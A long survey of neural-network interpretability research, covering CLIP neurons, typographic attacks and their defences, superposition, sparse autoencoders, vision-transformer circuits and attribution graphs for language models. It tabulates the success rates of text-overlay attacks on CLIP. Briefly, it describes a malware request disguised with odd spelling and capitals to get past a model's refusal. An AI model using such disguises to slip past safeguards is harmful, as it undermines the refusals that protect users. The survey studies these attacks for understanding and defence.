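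Neuron labels mattered more for CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some of its neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man in costume. Of 50 neurons sampled from one late layer, the team judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable.

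An attacker might be able to exploit such neurons by writing the name of something else on an object, because the word might activate the same neuron as the thing it names. To test this, the team pasted text onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering around 8% of the pixels, and counted how often the classifier's answer changed to the thing the text named.

| Target | Text | How the team found the text | Success |
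|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | Reading neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | Trying every class name | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | Reading neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | Dollar signs | Reading neurons | 36.4% |

Trying out class names also produced working attacks, so inspecting the neurons was not strictly necessary. But it did turn up effective words that were not class names, including the most effective one in the table. It is less clear that inspection came first. According to Goh and colleagues' contributions note, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images.

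The neurons also showed prejudiced associations. One responded both to words such as "terrorism" and to words such as "Muslim". OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes another that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Examining the neurons revealed these associations without anyone having to guess them first, though a tester might have thought to look for them.

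### Repairing a known fault

Four years later, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (*Dyslexify*, 2025) used the internals of CLIP to defend it against misleading text in images. They studied versions of CLIP that are vision transformers, in which separate units called attention heads move information between parts of the image. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on text, then switched them off one by one. They kept a head off only if this helped against misleading text, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point.

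The procedure silenced at most about a tenth of the heads. It raised accuracy on one set of images with misleading text by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on the same photographs without text by less than one point. In another test, turning the heads' attention towards or away from the image made the attacks stronger or weaker, which is good evidence at level 2. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and also found a separate route for written text.

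This repairs the fault without retraining, but people already knew about it and had other defences. Hufe and colleagues describe theirs as competitive with the best of these.

### What remains unexplained

Adversarial examples are still the largest gap. One network tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) was built specifically to resist them. It classifies 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 53.1% when AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, can change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 such resistant networks for ImageNet on the main public ranking and examines how much accuracy they lose on ordinary images.

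Theory has not settled whether adversarial examples are avoidable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs with opposing conclusions. Even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if the images of each class are spread widely enough through the space of possible images, but it need not have any if each class is concentrated in a small enough region.

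*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) states that adversarial examples have no widely accepted explanation and proposes superposition as a major cause. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, so that their interference adds up. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others. Raising each of the 100 by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for "cat", although each change is small.

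In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and that training on attacked examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a strong attack increased the average number of active sparse-autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But they could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they can't say how much it contributes to the network's vulnerability to attack. They also suggest another explanation for the results with relabelled photographs, which is that the invisible changes teach a new network something because they carry interfering combinations of ordinary useful features.

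Several smaller questions are also open:

- Most neurons in InceptionV1's later layers had no good explanation when the Circuits project ended.
- Retraining on repainted images makes ResNet-50 rely on shape, but Geirhos and colleagues measured the change in its answers, not in its circuits.
- CLIP could often tell that a photograph showed San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city and no neat combination of neurons that stood for it.
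- Feature visualization worked poorly on the largest CLIP model, for reasons that Goh and colleagues could not identify.
- Mechanistic work on vision transformers is "still emerging", as Ding and colleagues put it.

One could measure the overall gap directly by replacing the network with an explanation of it and checking how much accuracy remains. No published explanation appears to meet Goh's standard of replacing a whole large classifier without loss. The closest figure comes from CLIP, where Goh and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that uses an average of three neurons per class. People can read all of its weights, and its top five guesses included the right label 56.4% of the time. But this explains only the last step, since the rest of CLIP still has to compute those neurons' activations from the pixels.

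### Does understanding neurons have much practical use?

A sceptic can point out that researchers discovered texture bias, the power of small patches and the role of fragile patterns by testing behaviour, and that the texture bias finding concerned the same network that Olah's team was studying from the inside. Inspection helped at levels 1 and 2, where a heat map exposed the source tag, neuron labels suggested the word "trash", and switching off heads made CLIP safer. None of these successes needed a level 3 explanation of how weights compute a feature. Potts, who defends interpretability, concedes that gains in AI safety seem to have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design.

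Defenders of interpretability can answer that the comparison is unfair. Olah's small team was studying how a network detects curves and did not set out to predict how it would label a cat with elephant skin. Behavioural experiments also require someone to think of the right question. The source tags were in a public collection for years, and ordinary accuracy tests could not reveal them because the tags helped on the test images too. Potts adds that the discovery of register tokens in vision transformers, extra slots that the network can use for its own calculations, led to better models. He also counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the record look considerably better.

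The defenders are right about levels 1 and 2, which have helped researchers notice shortcuts nobody was looking for and locate the parts of a network responsible for a known fault. Level 3 has no comparable record of benefit, but it has covered so little of any network that this is weak evidence against it. A fairer test would be to have researchers predict from a classifier's weights how it will behave in an experiment nobody has run yet.

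## InceptionV1 and vision transformers revisited, 2024 to 2026

Two examples from InceptionV1 did much to persuade researchers that neural networks mix unrelated features together. One is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other is a circuit in which a neuron that detects cars feeds later neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found this circuit in 2019 and described it in *Zoom In*.

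Superposition explains the neuron's response to both cats and cars as a way for the network to represent more features than it has neurons. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same part of a photograph, so they can share a neuron with little risk of confusion, and other neurons indicate which of the two is present. The pairing is arbitrary, so knowing that the neuron responds to cats doesn't help predict what else activates it.

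The circuit seemed to show the network storing a feature this way. Suppose three neurons each detect one breed of dog. A beagle activates one of them at strength 2, while a car activates all three at strength 1. A later neuron that adds the three activations and subtracts 2 gets 2 − 2 = 0 for the beagle and 3 − 2 = 1 for the car. It therefore detects the car, although none of the three neurons stands for cars.

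If networks work this way, researchers have to separate the features before they can interpret them. The Circuits team had no method for doing that in 2020, but by 2024 sparse autoencoders were available.

### The missing curve detectors

Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, which Olah's team had sorted neuron by neuron. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had neurons. Gorton presented the results in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* as a very early report based on examples. Gorton expected the examples to be typical but did not try to prove it.

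The curve detectors were a good test because researchers already knew what to look for. Ten neurons detect curves at different angles but leave gaps between those angles. Gorton drew artificial curves at many angles, as Cammarata's team had done, and found some features that match the known neurons and new ones that fill several of the gaps.

Some puzzling neurons also split into separate features. A neuron in layer 2 that the 2020 survey could not classify split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex edge filters. In layer 5, a neuron that responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

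Gorton's most detailed case is a neuron in layer 5 that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an artifact of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ, the penalty on active features. As λ rose, the double-curve feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew.

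An example with three neurons shows why this can happen. Suppose a curve at one angle produces the activations (1, 1, 0) and a curve at the other produces (1, 0, 1), where the first number is the double-curve neuron's activation. An autoencoder can rebuild (1, 1, 0) from a double-curve feature (1, 0, 0) and a correction (0, 1, 0), for a penalty of 2λ, or from one single-curve feature (0.71, 0.71, 0) at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A larger λ therefore favours single-curve features if the two curves seldom appear together.

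This is good evidence that single curves describe the activations more simply. It is weaker evidence about how the network uses them, because Gorton did not test whether later layers use the two curves separately. The results also don't establish that superposition is why the neurons respond to several things. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways this can happen. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, like the rotated axes for dogs and snow. Each neuron then responds to more than one feature, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Counting the autoencoder's features can't show whether the network has more features than neurons, because Gorton chose how many features the autoencoder would have.

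To save computing time, Gorton trained the layer 5 autoencoder on only one of the layer's four parallel branches, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. A later experiment on the whole layer showed that many features spread across branches, so the original autoencoder must have missed some of them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the branch Gorton used. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, which supports the pattern the Circuits team reported in 2021.

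### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an AI startup that does interpretability research. He had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). On 15 October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that he labels a working hypothesis. In it, he argues that he and Olah misread both examples.

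Cammarata objects to the car circuit because "nothing reads that combination". Storing car information in dog neurons is useful only if a later neuron recovers it, as in the example with three breeds, and he found no such neuron. He adds that he has never seen another circuit like it and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published one.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, gives more detail. Cammarata's team traced the circuit with automated agents and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, such as a car seen from the front. Generated images had shown dogs because ImageNet contains far more dogs than cars, so the search for a strongly activating image tended to end at a dog. This error is plausible, given how poorly generated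 images did in controlled tests.

Leiphone also reports that the signal from these neurons continues to later circuits for both cars and dogs. The disagreement is over whether that signal means "car" or "facing the camera". Photographs of cars from the side could help decide, because they should activate the group strongly if it stores "car" but only weakly if it detects a frontal pose.

For the cat-and-car neuron, the team adjusted feature visualization so that the images it produced would activate the network more like real photographs do. They also examined which images lower the neuron's value. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat raised it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it. Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. Because ReLU sets negative values to zero, later layers receive no information about how round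 an object is, but the round objects still help researchers understand what the neuron distinguishes.

The fireboat is the strongest part of this evidence, because superposition gives no reason to expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to spray. But people easily find a common theme in a row of pictures, and Szegedy and colleagues showed that rows for random directions looked just as coherent as rows for individual neurons. The curve detectors passed a harder test that used drawn curves, and this neuron could be tested the same way with drawn Vs of varying width and angle. The V-shape explanation would also have to account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

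*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) offers another possible check by splitting a polysemantic neuron according to the circuits that activate it. If Cammarata is right, cats and cars should activate the neuron largely through the same earlier detectors of slanted lines. If the neuron instead combines unrelated things, cats should activate it through fur and ears, and cars through windows and headlights.

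### A retrained InceptionV1

Cammarata makes a larger claim about the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He blames design faults that overloaded the later layers and weak tools that made those layers look even less interpretable. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added newer design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He rates 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer as easily interpretable.

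This approach is unusual because it changes the network instead of the method for inspecting it. According to Situational Intelligence's *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (2026), a short notice of a paper from September, researchers have a mature set of methods for explaining vision networks, from heat maps to circuits, and have put almost all their effort into building and comparing them.

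Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. He had expected the opposite because of superposition, in which a network short of neurons combines unrelated things.

To test the idea further, he cut layer 5 of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, according to Leiphone. He chose this layer because the signal has no path around it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing the ten detectors for particular angles, and two responded to round shapes.

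The experiment is a fair challenge to the simplest version of superposition, but *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts tangling only when features are rarely active. Lines and round shapes are common in photographs, so a layer with ten neurons might just keep the most important features and drop the rest. A stronger test would reduce the number of neurons in a later layer, where features such as fire engines and beagles are rare. The smaller network's loss of accuracy would also matter, because a large loss could mean that it had discarded most of its features instead of tangling them.

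The messy neurons in the original design stayed messy when Cammarata retrained it. To explain them, he followed the least legible ones he could find through training and saw them start responding to related things. He calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds new responses as a branch grows smaller branches. In Leiphone's illustration, a neuron responds first to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. A researcher who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

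A long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a plausible chain constructed afterwards proves little. But the hypothesis also predicts that each offshoot should appear in training after the concept it grew from, and close to it. Anyone who saves copies of a network during training can check this, and can also check whether other people, shown only the early copies, can guess where a neuron will spread next.

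### Who has checked the results?

The 99% to 100% figure is the judgement of Cammarata and his colleagues, and it describes what neurons respond to. Readers can browse the retrained network online. In November Goodfire followed the essay with a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), but it is about language models. Cammarata makes a similar claim for those models. No outside group appears to have published a replication of the vision results.

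Even if the figure is right, the improvement from "almost none" has two causes that are hard to separate. Cammarata changed the network, but he also had better tools than in 2020, and Leiphone reports that these tools made many more neurons readable in the original InceptionV1 too. The new design therefore contributed only the difference between the old and new networks when both are studied with the same tools and the same standard for "interpretable", and that difference must be smaller than the headline suggests.

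The claim also conflicts with the automated scores of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which InceptionV1 ranked highest of 835 networks and more accurate networks tended to score lower. Cammarata has said, according to Leiphone, that better models are easier to interpret. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over neurons throughout a network, so a bad last layer could have little effect on the score if the other layers were good. Their networks differed in size, training data and design, while Cammarata held size and data fixed. Their score also measures whether the photographs that strongly activate a neuron look alike, which could penalise a neuron that detects V shapes in both foxes and fireboats.

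The overall trend still holds, since later designs had years of the improvements Cammarata credits and still didn't score higher. Someone could run Zimmermann's scoring program on the last layer of both versions of InceptionV1. If the new layer's score barely rose, the improvement would depend on Cammarata's way of describing neurons.

The conflict with Gorton's results is narrower. Gorton studied the first five layers, while Cammarata's most dramatic change was in the last. The fur-boundary neuron that Gorton split would also fit recursive generalization, because boundaries with fur develop naturally from boundaries. Curves at two opposed angles are harder to explain this way, although the squeezed layer shows that a network can treat curves at all angles as one concept.

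The studies disagree about whether autoencoders make features clearer. Gorton found examples of features that were more specific than the nearest neurons, but Leiphone reports that in Cammarata's tests the autoencoder's features responded several times more broadly than the neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic improvement from autoencoders in a small trial. The drawn curves still confirm Gorton's curve features, but this doesn't show that a typical autoencoder feature is better than a typical neuron.

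### Features in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. It was the main design that the Circuits team never studied, and researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to interpret it. The largest survey, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), covers a standard classifier (ViT), CLIP, and DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels.

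The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Early features respond to colours and lines within a single patch. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls inside one patch. The second layer of ViT has curve detectors that together cover every angle. Later features respond to object parts, such as the foreheads of many different animals.

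In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. The "neurons" here appear to be single entries of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. Cammarata's argument for language models is about MLP neurons, so this result doesn't clearly contradict it, and a comparison with MLP neurons would be more relevant. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some stood for things people seldom name, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

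The study then connected the features into circuits, with a separate circuit for each image:

1. Estimate how much each feature in the last layer contributes to the correct label, and keep the top k.
2. In the layer below, keep the k features with the largest effect on the ones already chosen.
3. Repeat down to the first layer.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit has features for green in the early layers, round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9.

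To measure faithfulness, the researchers kept only the circuit C and set the other features to typical values:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is the score for the correct label minus the average score over all labels, G is the full set of features and ∅ is an empty circuit. If m is 10 with all features, 2 with none and 8 with the circuit, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 75%. To check whether the connections are right, the researchers use a second measure, causality, which is how much activity the circuit's later features lose when they remove its earlier ones. The results are averages over 1,500 photographs and a range of circuit sizes.

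| | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Faithfulness, best circuit of neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Faithfulness, best circuit of features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |
| Causality, best circuit of features | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |

The faithfulness figures are high, but on average the later features kept nearly half their activity after the researchers removed the earlier ones. The circuits therefore reproduce the model's answer much better than they account for their own intermediate steps. Some of the remaining activity comes from error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. For example, one error term is an input to a feature that detects the left side of objects. The method also skips attention and the MLPs, so it shows that line features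 lead to a curve feature but not how the weights combine them.

The circuits did help reduce the model's reliance on misleading cues. ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti, and the circuit for one freight-car image contained a graffiti feature. The researchers removed such features for seven classes where earlier work had reported this problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's ability to tell real examples of a class from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.1 points. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses the whole training set, reached 0.917.

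Ding and colleagues studied the MLPs more directly by training transcoders on CLIP and DINO models. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a few active features, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. They used icons for 1,355 abstract concepts to study how a model recognises something the image doesn't show directly. For "angry", features for colours and simple shapes lead to features for fire or an upset face, which lead to the label. Their labelling method only allows words for things present in the image, which makes every circuit look sensible. The better evidence is that intervening on the intermediate features affected recognition of the abstract concept.

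### Following the connections

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections that a vision transformer needs to recognise a class. Each connection links two units, which are whole attention heads or MLPs, and carries what one adds to the residual stream to the later one.

They paired each photograph with a copy in which software had erased the object and filled in the background. For each connection in turn, they replaced the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the copy. If the score for the correct label hardly changed, they cut that connection permanently. In ViT-B, a standard mid-sized model, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the class being tested.

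High accuracy on one class is easy to achieve, because a circuit that labeled every image a corgi would get every corgi right. More impressively, the researchers could combine the circuits for two classes and use them to tell the classes apart without further training. Circuits for related classes also overlapped more. For example, the circuit for Pembroke corgis shared many more connections with the one for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers.

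The method also located the connections through which misleading text affects CLIP. Żukowska and colleagues suppressed the text signal there, which reduced the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. For attacks with text around the image's border, the success rate fell from 39.5% to 3.1%, but clean accuracy dropped by about seven points. Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect, so the location matters. As with Hufe's defence, people already knew about the fault.

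When the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, the circuits had an overlap of only 0.6 to 0.8 (the number of connections they shared divided by the number found in either). For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120 = 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues think the model has several partly redundant routes to the same answer, and suggest that a search should return a range of plausible circuits instead of one. Redundancy makes it harder to define a complete explanation, because a small circuit can be enough to produce an answer and still leave out routes that the model normally uses.

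### The level that vision has reached

At level 1, researchers have described a small sample of the features in three vision transformers, 200 per layer. If Cammarata's ratings hold up, nearly every neuron in the last layer of an improved InceptionV1 is also easy to interpret. Researchers have also reached level 2 for many classes, because they can remove a feature or cut a connection and predict roughly how the answer will change. In 2021 they could do this for selected neurons, and now they have automatic methods that work on any class.

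Researchers have made much less progress on level 3. The ten curve detectors of 2021 are still the best example of a computation that people have explained from the weights and rebuilt by hand. In the newer transformer circuits, researchers have mostly named the features at each step without explaining the arithmetic between them. Nobody has reached level 4. The circuits with 94.1% faithfulness come closest to replacing a model's computation, but each photograph needs a different circuit, and finding it requires running the original network first.

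## Language models on the same scale, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, in February 2019. Counting from that date makes language research look faster than it was, though the date is convenient for a comparison with image classifiers. Researchers had already looked inside earlier language networks. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 on recurrent networks, an older design, in which some neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. From 2016 to 2019 many researchers trained probes, small classifiers that test whether a layer's activations contain some piece of information, such as the length of a sentence. People who studied GPT-2 and its successors could also borrow methods that vision teams had spent years developing.

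### Automatic descriptions of neurons

The largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 MLP neurons, about thirty times as many neurons as InceptionV1, so labelling them by hand was impractical. Four years and three months after GPT-2 appeared, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had spent months on ten curve detectors. The method has three steps:

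1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Using only this explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activations on other passages.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and calculates a score, with 1 for a perfect match.

One explanation, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models.

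A low score doesn't show that a neuron is meaningless. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or the neuron may do something that no short sentence can describe. A high score has limits too, because the method doesn't measure how the neuron affects the output. A neuron that activates on full stops might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation would be the same either way.

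*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly. If a neuron represents a concept, it should activate on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others, and changing its activation should change how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented. GPT-4 had described every neuron in a language model, which nobody had done for a large image classifier, but most of its descriptions did not reach level 1.

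### Replacing neurons with features

Part of the trouble seemed to be that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It compares this neuron to one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars.

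Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, published five months after the GPT-4 experiment, applied a sparse autoencoder to a single-layer transformer. The autoencoder turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One feature responded to DNA sequences, another to Hebrew and a third to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The researchers found no similar neuron for Hebrew.

A member of the team then rated neurons and features on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which avoids the weakness of Szegedy's rows of top-ranked images. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't even guess what it represented, and the median feature scored 12. The sample was only 162 neurons and features, but features also did better in an automated test. Given an explanation of a feature, Claude predicted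 which tokens the feature made more likely and was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

The researchers also ran a control similar to one that many heat maps had failed. They shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model. They could interpret few of its features apart from those for single tokens, so the meaningful features in the original model depended on what it had learned.

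To measure how much the features left out, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This raised the model's prediction error by 21% as much as deleting the layer's contribution did. An autoencoder with 131,072 features reduced this to 5.5%. The researchers warned that each further improvement would probably take more features than the last.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported similar results around the same time, and researchers quickly scaled the method up. In mid-2024, a little over five years after GPT-2, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Nobody can read that many features one by one, so researchers rely on language models to label most of them. This brings back the problem with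 the 2023 explanations, although features are easier to label than neurons were.

### Two circuits from 2022

Some of the best explanations of language models concern attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1. These heads contain some of the mechanisms in a transformer that are easiest to understand.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can use a pair of attention heads to predict "Sally", even if "Aunt Sally" never appeared in its training data. The first head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before it. The second, called an induction head, attends from the final "Aunt" to the position that followed the earlier "Aunt", and makes the token there, "Sally", more likely. Researchers worked this out from the weights of small models with two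 layers of attention and no MLPs, which is level 3. In 2022, three years after GPT-2, Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic reported induction heads in larger models too.

Later that year Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name, "Mary". The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads and covers only one type of sentence. Wang's team tested it mainly by replacing the heads' outputs and watching the answer change, so most of the evidence is at level 2.

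Induction heads are the closest thing in language models to curve detectors. They perform a simple operation, appear in many models, and can be explained from their weights. Studying either circuit, however, reveals little about how a model stores or combines facts.

### How to draw an attribution graph

In March 2025, six years and one month after GPT-2, Anthropic published a method for tracing such steps through a commercial model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that lead to one output on one prompt:

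1. Train a transcoder to stand in for the model's MLPs. In this version, called a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
2. Run the original model on a prompt, and keep its attention weights fixed at the values they took. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, add an error term to make up the difference.
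3. For each pair of active features, calculate how much the earlier one adds to the later one.
4. Remove the features with little influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of them and loses around 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features from the texts that activate them, and group those with similar meanings.

In step 3, the contribution of feature s to feature t is

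A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the earlier feature's strength and w is the weight between the two, added up over all the direct paths that connect them. Because the attention weights are fixed, the contributions simply add up. Suppose a feature for "say Austin" receives input from a Texas feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, and from a capital-city feature with strength 3 and weight 0.4. An error term adds 0.3. The total is 2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.5, and removing the Texas feature should lower it to 1.5. These numbers are invented, but a real graph makes predictions of this kind, and researchers can test them on the original model.

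The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examines how Haiku correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state. The graph contains both routes. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other runs more directly from Dallas to Austin.

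To check the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence at level 2 because replacing an intermediate step produced the answer the explanation predicted.

With the same method, the researchers also found something less expected: when the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing those features and activating one for "green" changed the second line's last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found such rhyme features in about half the poems they examined.

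### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Like Olah's figure of 3,000 understood neurons, the estimate is a judgement by the people who built the tool, but it is unusually candid, and outsiders can try to improve on the rate.

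The failures have identifiable causes. The graph for the sentence about Aunt Sally shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. It leaves out the matching of "Aunt" with "Aunt", because the method takes the attention weights as given. The newer tool misses a mechanism that researchers understood in 2022. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. In another case, someone had disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly everything the graph showed for the disguised words was error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

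Even a clear graph may describe the transcoder more accurately than it describes the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features and comparing the effects with those predicted from the graph. The graph's values for the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured in the real model. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions, but the errors grew with each later layer.

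They also replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, without error terms. The altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Still, if the altered model matched half the time at every step, it would reproduce ten tokens in a row about once in a thousand attempts. This falls far short of the lossless replacement that Goh proposed as a standard.

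Other groups have adopted the method, so it has better outside support than the recent work on InceptionV1. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a free software library for making the graphs, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

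### Simpler weights

Transcoders add a second network whose errors researchers then have to account for. Two more recent approaches work on the weights directly.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had few connections to explain. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed parts of the model until only those needed for the task remained. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. The two tests show that the circuit was enough for the task and that the model had no good alternative route. Such alternative routes were a problem with circuits in vision transformers.

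*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights. It found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of ordinary models. For the sparse models, this is level 3 in the strictest sense, because it explains the weights themselves.

Nobody uses these sparse transformers. They are small, and forcing weights to zero makes a model less capable. OpenAI proposes training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse model and look for its equivalent in the ordinary one. The sparse model would be another stand-in, and it would again be unclear whether both models compute the answer in the same way.

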